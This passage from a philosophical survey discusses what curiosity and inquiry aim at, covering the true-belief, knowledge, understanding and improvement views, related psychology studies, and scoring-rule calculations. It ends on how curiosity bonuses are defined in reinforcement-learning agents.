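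Hu's explanation is that the contract requires enough evidence to convince the employer. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument. The detective owes the client what the client needs, which may be more than an answer that satisfies the detective. The detective also need not be curious about the murder, just as the person counting stairs need not be curious about them.

Kelp's other argument, which doesn't involve contracts, compares two detectives on the same case. Both form the justified true belief that the murderer works for a certain company, based on the same false confession. The first goes on holiday. The second discovers that the person who confessed has an alibi, and gives up the belief. Kelp thinks the second detective has made progress by exposing misleading evidence and ruling out a suspect. But the second detective still has no answer, and so hasn't reached the goal.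 The first started level with the second and has made no progress since, so the first hasn't reached it either. Since the first has a justified true belief, such a belief must fall short of the goal.

Hu doubts that exposing the confession brings the detective closer to knowing, since the detective has lost both the belief and the justification for it. Ruling out suspects does not always help either. In Kelp's later version, a prison guard is looking for an inmate who has drugs, and after clearing 70 of 100 suspects the guard might well conclude, wrongly, that nobody has any. Hu instead explains the detective's progress by pointing out that people inquiring into a question are often also inquiring into what the evidence is and whether it is good enough. By exposing the confession, the detective has replaced a false belief about the evidence with a true one.

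This makes the true-belief view much stronger, because Hu can say that the traveller with the stopped clock has partly failed, since they wrongly believe that the clock is good evidence of the time. But it also brings the view closer to the knowledge view. Hu has to say what the evidence must be good enough for, and if the answer is knowledge, then the inquirer is still aiming at knowledge.

### Inquiring into what one knows

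If inquiry aims at knowledge, there should be something wrong with inquiring into a question whose answer one already knows. In *Hedging and the ignorance norm on inquiry*, Sapir and van Elswyk defend the ignorance norm, under which one ought not to inquire into a question while knowing its complete answer. Whitcomb and Friedman had each proposed this norm in 2017. Sapir and van Elswyk give the example of Nikolai, who knows that he has leftover milk, wonders whether he has any, and opens the fridge to check.

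Sapir and van Elswyk also argue that no state weaker than knowledge rules out inquiry in this way. Friedman, their main opponent, holds that one ought not to inquire into a question while *believing* an answer to it. She imagines a police inspector, Morse, whose enemy has implanted memories that make him falsely believe he committed a murder. It would be strange for Morse to wonder who the murderer is, even though he doesn't know. Sapir and van Elswyk reply that Morse is justified in believing that he knows. Wondering would therefore be improper even though it wouldn't break the norm, because he has every reason to think it would.

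They argue against Friedman with the example of Boris, who looks into the fridge without his glasses. He comes to believe that a carton contains milk, but it might be kefir, which comes in similar cartons. He tells his wife that he believes there is milk but doesn't really know, and that he will find his glasses and check again. Nothing is wrong with what he says or does, and it would be just as reasonable if he had said he was almost certain. He can evidently believe an answer, even very confidently, and still properly inquire.

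The example is a good argument against the view that curiosity aims at plain belief. It does not show that curiosity aims at knowledge rather than justified true belief, because Boris knows that his view of the carton was poor, and a defender of justified true belief can say that he needs better evidence. Someone in a Gettier case also could not sensibly say that they have a justified true belief but were only lucky, since they are unaware of the luck.

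Sapir and van Elswyk suggest that the norm against inquiring into what one already knows comes from the aim of inquiry, since the aim of an activity produces rules for it. Just as a basketball team that has won a game has no reason to keep trying to win it, someone who knows the answer to a question has no reason to keep trying to find it out. They admit that an opponent could explain the norm in the same way by naming a different aim, though they find aims such as belief unpromising. The norm therefore fits the view that inquiry aims at knowledge but doesn't prove it.

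Smith argues that the norm is false. Emma, who wonders where her keys are although she knows, seems to break it. Sapir and van Elswyk say that people like her are excused because they justifiably believe they do not know. Smith answers that such people are often aware that they know. When a name is on the tip of your tongue, you can tell that it is in your memory, and this feeling is fairly reliable. She cites a 2005 experiment by Jordan Litman and colleagues, who asked people twelve general-knowledge questions and gave them the answers in sealed envelopes. Participants reported the most curiosity about answers that were on the tip of their tongue, and opened those envelopes most often. Smith thinks that curiosity helps people keep searching their memories, so it is working as it should and there is nothing to excuse.

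Some of those participants may not have known the answers, since a tip-of-the-tongue feeling can be mistaken. But Smith's argument requires only that many people in this state do know, which is hard to deny because people often recall a name after struggling for it. She suggests a narrower norm that forbids curiosity only about what one knows occurrently, with the answer in mind and ready for use. Curiosity might then aim at occurrent knowledge. This would be a small change for Whitcomb, who could say that knowledge one cannot recall doesn't satisfy curiosity, just as food in a locked cupboard doesn't satisfy hunger. Haziza's view would have to change more, because someone who knows that a name is stored in their memory does not want to pass from ignorance to knowledge.

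## The view that curiosity aims at understanding

A person can know the answer to a question and still be dissatisfied. Suppose a child asks why their house burned down. A fire chief who has examined the ruins says that faulty wiring caused the fire. The chief is reliable and the child believes the explanation, so the child knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But if the child has no idea how a wire could start a fire, the child does not understand why the house burned down. The example comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, and Grimm (2011) tells a version of it in *The Value of Understanding*.

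An adult who hears the same sentence from the chief may understand at once, because adults usually know that a damaged wire can overheat and set fire to the wood around it. The adult could also say what might have prevented the fire, such as a fuse that cut off the current. The child will probably ask how electricity burns things. This is the best reason to think curiosity aims at understanding, since the child got a true answer from a good source, not by luck, and still wants something more.

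### What Pritchard and Kvanvig claim

Pritchard himself uses the difference between knowing and understanding to support a claim about value. He thinks "we would surely rather understand than merely know", because understanding is always an achievement, whereas a visitor to Chicago can come to know where the Sears Tower is just by asking someone. This argument isn't directly about curiosity. People could prefer understanding even if knowledge were enough to satisfy their curiosity, just as a hungry person would rather have a feast than bread and soup, even though bread and soup are enough to end hunger.

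Kvanvig's 2003 book was also mainly about value. He argued that knowledge is worth no more than its parts, such as truth and justification, but that understanding has a special value. He was most interested in "objectual" understanding, the understanding of a whole subject, such as politics, rather than a single fact. His writing on curiosity at that time concerned perceived truth. Only his later work appears to make objectual understanding the goal of curiosity, as the philosopher Ilhan Inan notes in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy's *Symposium on Themes from Work of Ilhan Inan* (2016).

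According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, Kvanvig argues in *Curiosity and the response-dependent special value of understanding* (2013) that whatever people are motivated to pursue as a central part of ordinary thinking has value for that reason. He holds that curiosity supplies this motivation and that its goal is objectual understanding, and he concludes that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks. The argument relies on the claim that curiosity aims at understanding, so that claim needs separate support.

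He supports this view partly by rejecting three of Whitcomb's arguments for knowledge. He also appeals to the experience of working something out. In a passage from 2011 that Grimm quotes, he says that people have "aha" and "eureka" experiences when they seem to have understood a subject, and that these experiences end the investigation. He infers that understanding was also the aim of the investigation.

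The inference is doubtful for the same reason as in Whitcomb's pill example. A believer in astrology may stop wondering about their bad luck once the stars seem to explain it. Kvanvig can accept this, because he too separates sating a desire from reaching its goal. He could say that only real understanding is the goal of the believer's curiosity. Grimm adds that many "aha" experiences should not close an investigation. Someone who suddenly sees how to join nine dots with four straight lines can be sure they have solved the puzzle, but someone who thinks they have worked out how part of the world works usually has only the most likely explanation so far and should keep an open mind.

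Both philosophers also limit the view. Kvanvig concedes that justification can sometimes satisfy curiosity on a small scale. Grimm prefers to speak of a natural desire to make sense of things rather than curiosity, because people are often most curious about scandals or their own welfare. These concessions are sensible, but they mean that only some curiosity aims at understanding.

Kvanvig's theory of value doesn't favour understanding either. Miščević (2016), in *Epistemic Value. Curiosity, Knowledge and Response-Dependence*, agrees that curiosity gives its targets their value, but thinks the target is a fairly undemanding kind of knowledge. For example, he was happy to learn that some of Neptune's moons are rich in water, simply because it was interesting. *Understanding and veritism* separates what inquirers seek from what is basically valuable in another way, arguing that they can properly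 seek understanding even if truth is the basic good of thought.

### Understanding as a kind of knowledge

Defenders of knowledge can reply to the house fire example that understanding is a kind of knowledge, so a child who wants to understand the fire still wants knowledge. Aristotle held that to understand something is to know its causes, and Grimm is among the philosophers who defend this view today. The child knows what caused the fire but does not know how a current heats a wire or how a hot wire ignites wood. Once the child knows these things too, they seem to understand the fire.

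However, the knowledge cannot consist only of more statements. A student can memorise that force equals mass times acceleration and still be unable to say that the acceleration halves when the same force acts on twice the mass. Grimm also uses a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. Achilles gets the tortoise to agree that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and adds this as a further premise. The tortoise agrees to one such statement after another and still does not see that the conclusion follows. Grimm concludes that grasping a dependence takes more than agreeing that it holds.

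The reply therefore works only if this grasp counts as knowledge. Grimm thinks it does, because he takes knowledge to include understanding as well as knowing that something is so. This is reasonable, but it makes the knowledge view more demanding than it first appeared. On Whitcomb's theory, the child's curiosity should already be satisfied, because the child seems to know that the answer is faulty wiring. Whitcomb would have to say that the child either is now curious about a new question or does not yet fully know the answer to the old one.

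A more direct objection is that people may be able to understand by luck. Kvanvig gave the example of someone who reads a history of the Comanche that is true only by chance. Pritchard thinks that whether luck rules out understanding depends on the kind of luck. Suppose you ask an impostor dressed as a fire officer why your house burned down, and he happens to guess correctly. Pritchard thinks you neither know nor understand why it burned down. But suppose you ask a real officer when you could easily have asked one of several impostors nearby. Pritchard thinks you then understand why the house burned down, although you do not know why.

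If Pritchard is right, understanding is not a kind of knowledge, and curiosity about the fire could be satisfied without knowledge. Grimm holds that in each case you have both understanding and knowledge or neither. Pritchard's verdict about the real officer has some appeal, because you received a correct explanation from someone who had it, and it is hard to say what you still lack. But the same reasoning supports the conclusion that you know why the house burned down equally well, so the example is weak evidence that understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

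### Who won, and why dogs bark

Someone curious about who won last night's match can be completely satisfied by learning that the visitors did. They might then wonder how the visitors won, but many people would not. A defender of the understanding view could reply that this person understands *that* the visitors won, but "understands" here usually means only "knows".

The question "Why do dogs bark?" is different. Suppose a vet answers, "To communicate." Even if this is true and the vet is reliable, most people who really wondered would feel they had learned very little. They might want to know what a bark does for a dog that a growl does not, or why some dogs bark at an empty street.

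Whitcomb could treat these as new questions, but people often repeat the original one, as in "Yes, but *why* do they bark?" This suggests that they were asking for more from the beginning, and that the vet gave them only part of an answer. Similarly, philosophers commonly hold that whether you know who someone is depends on the interests of whoever is asking.

This seems to be the best way to reconcile the two examples. The football fan wants to know which team won, and the person who asks about dogs wants to know how barking depends on other things. Knowledge in Grimm's broad sense can satisfy both, but only the second needs understanding. The dog example is therefore a good objection to the view that knowing any true answer is enough, but a poor one to the view that curiosity aims at knowledge.

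### Useful falsehoods

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, it has to be true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that understanding can include falsehoods, even central ones. One of her examples is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. The law describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, and no such gas exists.

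The ideal gas law can still help someone who wonders why their car tyres are harder in summer. A tyre's volume and the amount of air in it stay roughly the same, so the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature. If the air warms from about 7 to 35 degrees Celsius (280 to 308 kelvin), its pressure rises by about a tenth. If a false model could satisfy this person's curiosity, satisfying it would not require knowledge or true belief.

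Pritchard replies that people can use the law without believing that ideal gases exist. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can treat the law as a useful fiction that helps them reach truths. A scientist who believed that ideal gases were real would understand gases less well than one who didn't. Elgin agrees that people can accept the law without believing it. So the driver can end up with the true belief that the pressure rises roughly in proportion to the temperature, and with no false beliefs. The example therefore does little to show that falsehoods satisfy curiosity.

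Elgin's other examples are harder to explain this way. A second grader believes that humans descended from apes, when strictly speaking humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Copernicus believed that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle, but Kepler later showed that its path is an ellipse. Elgin thinks that both the child and Copernicus had some understanding, and neither was using a fiction. One can answer that they understood as much as they got right, such as that humans are related to apes and that the Earth moves around the sun. The true part of what they believed would then partly satisfy their curiosity.

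The most plausible position is that understanding a subject requires one's main claims about it to be at least roughly true, and that people can understand it to a greater or lesser degree. Students who get a bad grade may say that they only *thought* they understood the subject, which would make no sense if understanding did not depend on the facts. Without a truth requirement, two people could also understand a subject equally well while each denied everything the other believed about it. But requiring every belief to be true would be too strict, because one small mistake would then deprive an expert of understanding.

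The view that curiosity aims at understanding faces a problem because understanding comes in degrees. A fan either knows who won a game or does not, but Kepler understood the planets better than Copernicus did, and astronomers today understand them better still. None of them has had the whole truth. Anyone who holds this view has to say how much understanding is enough to satisfy curiosity, and it is hard to see how one answer could suit a child, a driver and an astronomer.

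### Certain of the truth but not acquainted with the thing

Inan gives a different reason for thinking that knowing a truth can leave curiosity unsatisfied. In a chapter of Fairweather's *Virtue Epistemology Naturalized* (2014), Inan distinguishes curiosity about whether something is so from "objectual" curiosity, such as curiosity about who or what something is. Sherlock Holmes wonders who murdered Smith but has no suspects, so he is not wondering whether any particular statement is true. The murderer then telephones him, gives the name Ralph and describes the crime in enough detail to convince him. Holmes now knows that Ralph is the murderer, but he can still truthfully say that he does not know who the murderer is.

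The police were in a similar position in the early 1990s with the Unabomber, a name for the unknown sender of a series of mail bombs. They could establish that the Unabomber had sent a particular bomb and still be curious about who the Unabomber was.

Inan thinks that Holmes and the police needed to become better acquainted with the person they were curious about, to a degree that depends on their interests. But acquaintance is not always enough. Someone who wonders what colours are on the Jamaican flag has seen those colours many times but does not know that they are the ones on the flag. To satisfy this kind of curiosity, a person must also know that the thing they are acquainted with is the thing they were asking about.

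In the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, Inan extends the point to questions about whether something is so. A person can be certain that a statement is true yet be ignorant of the fact that makes it true. Inan concludes that even truth held with certainty cannot be the ultimate goal of inquiry. Inan's account doesn't require understanding in the sense that matters for the house fire, because Holmes does not need to grasp how anything depends on anything else. Inan is willing to use Kvanvig's word "understanding", but thinks the ordinary idea of knowing a person or thing is exactly what the theory needs.

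Whitcomb, like Haziza, treats curiosity about an object as curiosity about questions concerning it. On this view, Holmes still wants to know the caller's real name, where he lives and what he looks like. This explains the detective cases well, since the police could learn who the Unabomber was from a file, without meeting him.

Inan's view is more convincing about experiences. Someone who has never eaten a pineapple can read a lot about its taste and still wonder what it is like. Whitcomb could say that tasting one would give them the knowledge that it tastes like *this*, but he would have to accept that no description could have given them that knowledge.

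### What people find satisfying

In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (2020), Liquin and Lombrozo report three studies of what makes people seek explanations, with 867 participants in total. In the first, 195 adults each saw eight "why" questions from Reddit, such as why ice cubes crackle when someone pours liquid on them. For each one, they rated how curious they were, how surprising the fact was, how much they expected to learn from the answer and several other things. They then chose three of the eight answers to read.

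People were most curious when they expected to learn something or thought the answer would be useful. Surprise, novelty and other comparisons with what people already believed explained 21% of the variation in curiosity. Adding what people expected from the answer raised this to 51%. For the choice of answers, the figure rose only from 5% to 9%. The choices are probably better evidence, because people who like a question may give it high ratings on everything. The results fit both views, because "learning" could mean gaining either a fact or some understanding.

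Some evidence suggests that curiosity about explanations is distinctive. Liquin and Lombrozo found that its predictors fall into three groups, and that this pattern held for different sets of "why" questions but not for factual questions. *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation* also distinguishes a felt need for explanation from general curiosity. These findings concern what arouses curiosity, so they do not establish that curiosity about explanations is satisfied by something different from what satisfies other curiosity.

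Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, looked at satisfaction more directly in five studies with 1,629 adults. In the first two, people read short explanations from a children's book or from textbooks, and they were more satisfied when they thought they had learned something useful. In the second study, 396 people also took a four-question multiple-choice test. Their scores had no detectable relation to their satisfaction, but such a short test may have missed some learning. In the third study, 320 people tried to write down explanations from memory, and those who remembered more had been slightly more satisfied.

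The fourth study used good explanations and bad ones, some of them circular. The researchers added irrelevant technical details to some of the explanations, such as facts about the brain in an explanation of a psychological effect. Experts had confirmed that these details explained nothing further. The 525 participants preferred good explanations to bad ones, but the details also made them somewhat more satisfied. They thought the details had taught them something relevant, although they remembered the explanations no better.

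In the last study, 204 people took a fake test that supposedly predicted which explanations would suit them. The researchers then labelled explanations at random. People found an explanation more satisfying when it was labelled as one they would learn a lot from, and they thought they had learned more when it was labelled as one they would find satisfying.

Feeling that one understands is therefore an unreliable sign of understanding. This is a problem for the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's view that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. If she were right, people should be better at telling when they have learned something. The philosopher J. D. Trout gives historical examples of people mistaking the feeling for understanding, such as the doctors who thought they could see how black bile caused melancholy. Satisfaction still has some use, since people in the fourth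 study did prefer the good explanations. Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) conclude in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective* that seeking explanations can still play an important part in learning.

The second study also casts some doubt on Kvanvig's claim that the sense of understanding closes an investigation. People were less curious about a question after reading the answer, but their curiosity did not fall further when they found the answer more satisfying. The more satisfied they were, the more curious they were about related questions. However, it is odd to ask people how much they want to know an answer they have just read, so some of them may have been reporting an interest in the topic instead.

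## The view that inquiry aims at improvement, with no final state

True belief, knowledge and understanding are all states a person could reach and then stop inquiring. Several philosophers now deny that inquiry aims at any such final state. In *The Aim of Inquiry*, Archer (2021) argues that to inquire into a question is to aim at improving one's epistemic standing on it. Archer rejects the proposals that inquiry aims at knowledge or justified belief, along with Whitcomb's claim that an inquiry has gone wrong if it ends in anything less than knowledge. If Archer is right, inquiring is like getting fit, in that further improvement is usually possible.

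Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, understands improvement broadly. A person can improve by coming to know an answer, understanding it better, becoming more certain of it, spotting a mistake in their reasoning or dropping a false belief about the subject.

In one of Falbo's cases, inquiry improves someone's position without answering her question. Gertrude wonders why Bertrand Russell gave up smoking. In fact Russell never gave up his pipe, so her question has no true answer. Some philosophers hold that one should inquire only into questions one knows to have true answers, so Gertrude should not be asking hers. Falbo thinks this rule is too strict, since inquiry is often how people find out that they were confused. Falbo's own rule forbids inquiry only when it is rational to be sure that it won't improve one's position. It allows Gertrude to inquire if she has strong but misleading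 evidence that Russell quit, and she will be better off when she learns that he didn't.

This argument is persuasive about when people may inquire, but less so about what they aim at. Falbo grants that Gertrude probably expects to learn why Russell quit and gets something else. Someone who thinks inquiry aims at knowledge can say that she aimed to know why he quit and failed, and that what she gained instead was a by-product.

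The view also needs cases in which someone has reason to keep inquiring after they know the answer. In earlier work, Falbo described Fatima, a surgeon who has spent the morning studying a patient's file and knows she has to remove the left kidney. Before operating, she asks a colleague to confirm it. *Inquiry and reasons* (Logins 2024) quotes a similar case from Jessica Brown (2008). A student sees a surgeon reading the patient's notes and asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate without checking.

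### Checking what one already knows

In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard (2022) argues that people can rationally double-check something while still knowing it. Double-checkers investigate something they already think is true. People who only go through the motions don't count, such as Eliza, who is certain that she bought cinema tickets and looks up the confirmation to calm an anxious friend.

Woodard gives ordinary examples. Deming knows that she locked her door, but she goes back to check. Riley solves an equation in an exam, gets x = 15, and checks the answer by substituting it into the equation. Sam remembers packing a bottle of sriracha on Monday, but he looks in his bag on Thursday so that he won't start to doubt that he packed it before his trip on Saturday. Carla and her colleagues know from light microscopy that blood platelets contain structures called dense bodies. They look again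 with an electron microscope, which relies on different physical processes and so is open to different errors.

Deming becomes certain, and may come to know that she knows. Riley becomes more confident, Sam's credence becomes harder to shake, and Carla's team gets better justification and some protection against a faulty method. Woodard needs only one of these gains to be compatible with already knowing the answer. An opponent who denied that any of them is would have to set the standard for knowledge so high that people hardly ever met it.

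Some philosophers reply that people lose their knowledge while they double-check it. Woodard objects that careful people would then know less than careless people who never check anything. This is a good objection, since checking seems to be part of maintaining one's knowledge.

### Beddor's history student

Beddor gives a more formal argument, using the example of Tess, a student about to take a Roman history test. She has studied and knows that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476. But she studied a while ago, and her credence in the date is 0.96. The teacher then announces that the date will be on the test and gives the class five minutes with their books.

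The argument starts from the claim that a rational person can know something without being completely certain of it. A higher credence in a truth is also more accurate than a lower one, so 0.99 would be more accurate than Tess's 0.96. A credence that could be more accurate is not as good as it could be. Beddor then claims that inquiry into a question aims to make one's credence in the answer as good as possible. It follows that Tess knows the date but has not reached the aim of inquiry, so that aim cannot be knowledge.

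Beddor supports the first claim by pointing to how people talk. Saying that the gardener knows *for certain* where the butler was is a stronger claim than saying that the gardener knows it. A teacher who watches Tess write "476" can remark that she knew that one without supposing that she had no doubt. Philosophers who follow Williamson in identifying a person's evidence with what they know can resist this claim. On their view, a rational person gives credence 1 to whatever they know, so if Tess is rational, she doesn't know the date. This blocks the argument, but it means that many ordinary remarks about what people know are false.

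Someone who thinks inquiry aims at knowledge is more likely to reject the claim about what inquiry aims at, because that claim assumes a different aim. Beddor answers that knowledge seemed a good aim only because it is a valuable state, so anyone attracted to it should accept the more general aim of having the most valuable credences. But knowledge might also be valuable because it lets us stop inquiring and get on with other things.

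Beddor also gave a slightly simplified version of the story to 100 people recruited online and asked whether Tess should check the date. Ninety percent said she should, to make sure. The others said there was no point, since she already knew the answer. This is some evidence that most people don't find it pointless to check something one already knows, and Beddor claims little more for it. The result doesn't show why they think so. Tess has a test to pass, which gives her a reason to check regardless of what inquiry aims at. Some participants may also have doubted that someone knows the answer if she needs to make sure of it. Beddor didn't ask them whether Tess was still curious.

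### How much more accurate?

Beddor's argument requires only that a higher credence in a truth is more accurate. A scoring rule also measures how much more accurate it is. Under two common rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, a lower score is better. For a person's credence *c* in a statement, the Brier score is the squared distance between *c* and the statement's truth value, which is (1 − *c*)² if the statement is true and *c*² if it is false. The logarithmic score is −ln *c* if the statement is true and −ln(1 − *c*) if it is false. Engineers often use the logarithmic score as a prediction loss.

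| Credence in a truth | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 0.96 | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

Tess scores better at 0.99 than at 0.96 under both rules, but she has much less room to improve than a classmate who is only 0.6 confident. Of the total improvement between 0.6 and 0.99, about 99% by the Brier score and 94% by the logarithmic score comes before 0.96. This may partly explain why knowledge seems like a natural place to stop, even though neither score changes suddenly at the point where a person starts to know.

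The rules differ more in how they penalize confident mistakes. If the statement is false, a credence of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Its logarithmic score is 4.6, and this penalty grows without limit as the credence approaches 1.

On either score, a person who is 0.99 confident in a lucky guess does as well as a person who is 0.99 confident and knows. Beddor therefore leaves open whether accuracy is all that makes a credence good. Suppose Poirot is certain that the butler did it because the gardener told him so, and the gardener is right but could easily have been lying. A DNA test can't make Poirot more confident, but it can make his credence safe. On a view that values safety as well as accuracy, he still has a reason to run the test.

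On Beddor's view, inquiry does have a final state, since a credence can be as good as possible, but people rarely reach that state. Archer and Falbo don't name a best state.

### The value of free evidence

Tess cannot expect to improve her score simply by deciding to be more confident. With a credence of 0.96, she expects a Brier score of 0.96 × 0.0016 + 0.04 × 0.9216, or 0.0384. If she raised her credence to 0.99 without new evidence, her expected score, judged by her present credence, would be slightly worse, at 0.0393. A scoring rule is strictly proper if each credence, judged by itself, has a better expected score than any other credence. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

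By contrast, Tess can expect looking in the book to make her more accurate. Suppose she thinks the book would give the date as 476 with probability 0.99 if that is right, and with probability 0.01 if it isn't. If she reads 476, which she thinks has about a 95% chance of happening, her credence should rise to about 0.9996. If she reads another date, it should fall to about 0.195. Averaged over both possibilities, her expected Brier score (lower is more accurate) falls from 0.0384 to about 0.008.

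I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, a person making practical decisions never expects to do worse by gathering free evidence and using it. As Beddor explains, Graham Oddie extended this result in 1997 to the epistemic value of credences. A person's expected epistemic value after looking at new evidence is never lower than before, and it is higher if the evidence might change their credences.

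The result depends on several assumptions. The measure of value must be suitable, and any strictly proper measure qualifies. Gathering the evidence must require no sacrifice and must not change the facts in question. The person must also update by conditionalization, which means that after learning something they adopt the credences they previously had on the supposition that it was true.

Tess can expect looking to make her more accurate and still end up less accurate. If the Empire did fall in 476 but her book has a misprint, her credence in the truth drops to 0.195, and her Brier score worsens from 0.0016 to about 0.65. If she were already certain of the date, conditionalizing on new evidence could not change her credence, so the result would give her no reason to look.

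Tess would also expect to gain from spending her five minutes reading about the Second Punic War, and might gain more, so Beddor concludes only that she has *a* reason to check the date. Similarly, if Poirot is 0.98 confident that the butler did it and is unlikely to find much more evidence, he may do better to move on to another case. This answers the worry that an aim people rarely reach would keep them inquiring forever.

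### Replies on behalf of knowledge

One reply is that the checker has a new question. Beddor describes Mia, a scientist who knows from her own experiments that a certain drug makes mice hyperactive, though she is not completely certain. Another researcher emails her the data from a much larger study. Mia doesn't know what that study found, so perhaps that is her new question. But she may care about the study only because it bears on the old one. Woodard adds that there is no other plausible question for Riley, who just wants to be surer that x = 15. Even if Deming wants to find out whether she *knows* that the door is locked, she does so by finding out whether it is locked. The reply may work for a few cases, but it is unlikely to work for all.

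Another reply is that the checker is not really inquiring. Beddor answers that Mia collects evidence to settle a question and revises her credence in light of it, as inquirers normally do. Fatima's case is less clear. She could naturally tell her colleague that she only wants confirmation and isn't trying to figure out which kidney to remove. If confirming is not inquiring, knowledge could still be the aim of inquiry, but a theory of inquiry would then leave out much of what careful people do. *Inquiry* (Weatherson, 2024) suggests that people can properly inquire into what they know by setting some of their knowledge aside. Riley might do this by testing 15 in the equation without assuming it is right.

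Other philosophers think that whether someone knows something depends partly on their practical situation. On this view, Tess may stop knowing the date once she has a chance to check it. Beddor objects that knowledge would then come and go too easily. Tess would know the date again if the teacher announced a $10,000 charge for opening the book, then stop knowing it if the teacher admitted to joking.

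Beddor finds it more promising to say that knowledge is good enough and anything beyond it is optional. Against this, Beddor imagines a library with two books that are equally quick and pleasant to read. One would give Eva knowledge of the answers to her questions, and the other would give her the same answers with complete certainty. It would be odd for her to choose the first. But this shows only that certainty is better than knowledge. A defender of knowledge can agree and add that Eva would still find out what she wanted to know by reading the first book.

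### Knowledge and dogmatism

The view that inquiry aims at knowledge also seems to imply that people who know something should avoid further evidence. In *Dogmatism & Inquiry*, Carter and Hawthorne illustrate this with a bag of three balls, each red or black, with at least one of each colour. You repeatedly draw a ball, look at it and put it back. After enough draws, you know that two are red. If that is all you care about, another draw cannot bring you closer to the aim, since you already know. But a long run of black balls could mislead you and make you lose that knowledge, so you should stop drawing. By the same reasoning, if Stella knows from a timetable that her train leaves from platform 2, she must not glance at the departures board.

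That is hard to accept, and the improvement view can explain why. Looking at the board might make Stella more confident, and from her own perspective she can expect it to make her more accurate. Beddor gives the same explanation for why it would be absurd for Mia to delete the email with the new data to protect what she knows.

Carter and Hawthorne want to keep knowledge as the only aim. They argue that because people can know something without knowing that they know it, a person who tries to do everything that is epistemically required of them may have reason to check. Beddor objects to solutions of this type. If people can know something without being certain of it, they can also know *that they know it* without being certain. Tess might be in this position, and she would still seem to have a reason to open the book.

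Brown (2025), who described the surgeon and her notes, accepts in *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism* that there is a problem but rejects several solutions, including the idea that inquiry aims at something stronger than knowledge. Brown instead proposes that the norms of inquiry depend on the inquirer's situation.

### Whether inquiry has an aim at all

The improvement view has its own problem, because it must explain what the various improvements have in common. Logins presents this as a dilemma. If certainty, knowledge and understanding have nothing in common, it is unclear why they are all aims of *inquiry*. If they do, the common element looks like the single aim of inquiry after all. Logins accepts the second option and proposes that all inquiry aims at finding sufficient reasons, which lead to knowledge, certainty or understanding in different cases. Beddor looks for unity in the value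 of credences, whereas Falbo doubts that anything systematic can be said.

More basically, Jane Friedman questions in *The aim of inquiry?* (2024) whether inquiry has an aim of its own, apart from the aims of the people who do it. She can still hold that one ought not to inquire into what one already knows, since a rule against an activity need not come from the activity's aim.

David Thorstad also denies that inquiry has a built-in aim. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his work, he argues that a knowledge aim would lead people with limited time to make the wrong trade-offs. For example, someone with an hour to spare might be able to either learn the answer to one question or make good progress on ten others. If only knowledge counted, that progress would be worth nothing. Thorstad also points out that rules of thumb are often the most efficient way to inquire, even though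 they may not produce knowledge.

In *Intentions and Inquiry*, Daniel Friedman (2025) explains the demands on inquirers as ordinary demands of planning. Someone who intends to find something out has to take the necessary steps, just like someone who intends to build a shed.

### From inquiry to curiosity

Most of these arguments concern inquiry, which is an activity, and they don't automatically apply to curiosity. Beddor suggests that curiosity and wondering may aim at knowledge, even if inquiry in general aims at something more. This would fit Whitcomb's point that it is odd to claim both to know something and to be curious whether it is true. Woodard gives the example of someone who claims to know that they bought cinema tickets but says they are checking anyway. Woodard sees nothing wrong with this, but agrees that it would sound odd if they said they were wondering whether they had bought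 them, and concludes that people can inquire without wondering.

Like curiosity, Mia's wish to find out *for certain* is directed at a question she treats as open, and it moves her to look for evidence. But people would more naturally call it a wish to be sure, and, as Haziza noted, we don't say we are "curious to be sure". When Deming walks back to her door, she is probably being careful rather than curious.

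People can also satisfy their curiosity without inquiring. Philosophers have imagined a man with an implant that detects when he is curious and immediately gives him the answer, which he knows with certainty. He is often curious and always satisfied, but he never inquires into anything. An argument about when an inquiry should stop therefore does not establish what satisfies curiosity.

Improvement alone is also not enough to satisfy curiosity about a particular question. If you wonder which of six friends sent you an unsigned card, and you learn that it wasn't Ann, that is an improvement, but you are still curious who sent it, perhaps more than before.

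The part of the view that applies best to curiosity concerns understanding. Logins, who treats inquiry and curiosity together, gives the example of a slime mould that can learn although it has no brain. A person may know that scientists say it can learn because it changes its path after meeting an obstacle, and still be curious about why it can learn. This is a clearer case of curiosity continuing after knowledge than Tess or Deming, because the person is clearly curious. But Logins concedes that "Why can it learn?" can be a request either for evidence that the slime mould learns or for an explanation of how it does so, and the person knows only the evidence.

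## What a curiosity bonus rewards in a learning machine

In the usual design, a curious machine gets more reward when its predictions are wrong. People often describe it instead as getting a reward for predicting better, which makes it look like a good example of the improvement view. On that view, inquirers seek a better position on a question and may never reach a final one.

Engineers sometimes blur the difference between rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction error and rewarding it for the error itself. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) says that one family of rewards encourages actions that "reduce the error/uncertainty" in an agent's predictions. Yet the bonus the paper defines grows with the error, so an agent collects more of it by going where its world model predicts poorly.

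### Two parts with opposite objectives

In this design, training the policy maximizes the same error term that training the world model minimizes, as *Curiosity & Entropy Driven Unsupervised RL in Multiple Environments* (2024) notes.

Pathak and colleagues combined everything into one formula. Training minimizes

−λ*R* + (1 − β)*L*ᵢ + β*L*ₘ

Here *R* is the total reward the agent can expect, including the bonus, and *L*ₘ is the world model's loss. *L*ᵢ is the loss of another network, which selects the features that the world model predicts. λ and β weight the parts. The prediction error appears both in *R*, which is subtracted, and as *L*ₘ, which is added.

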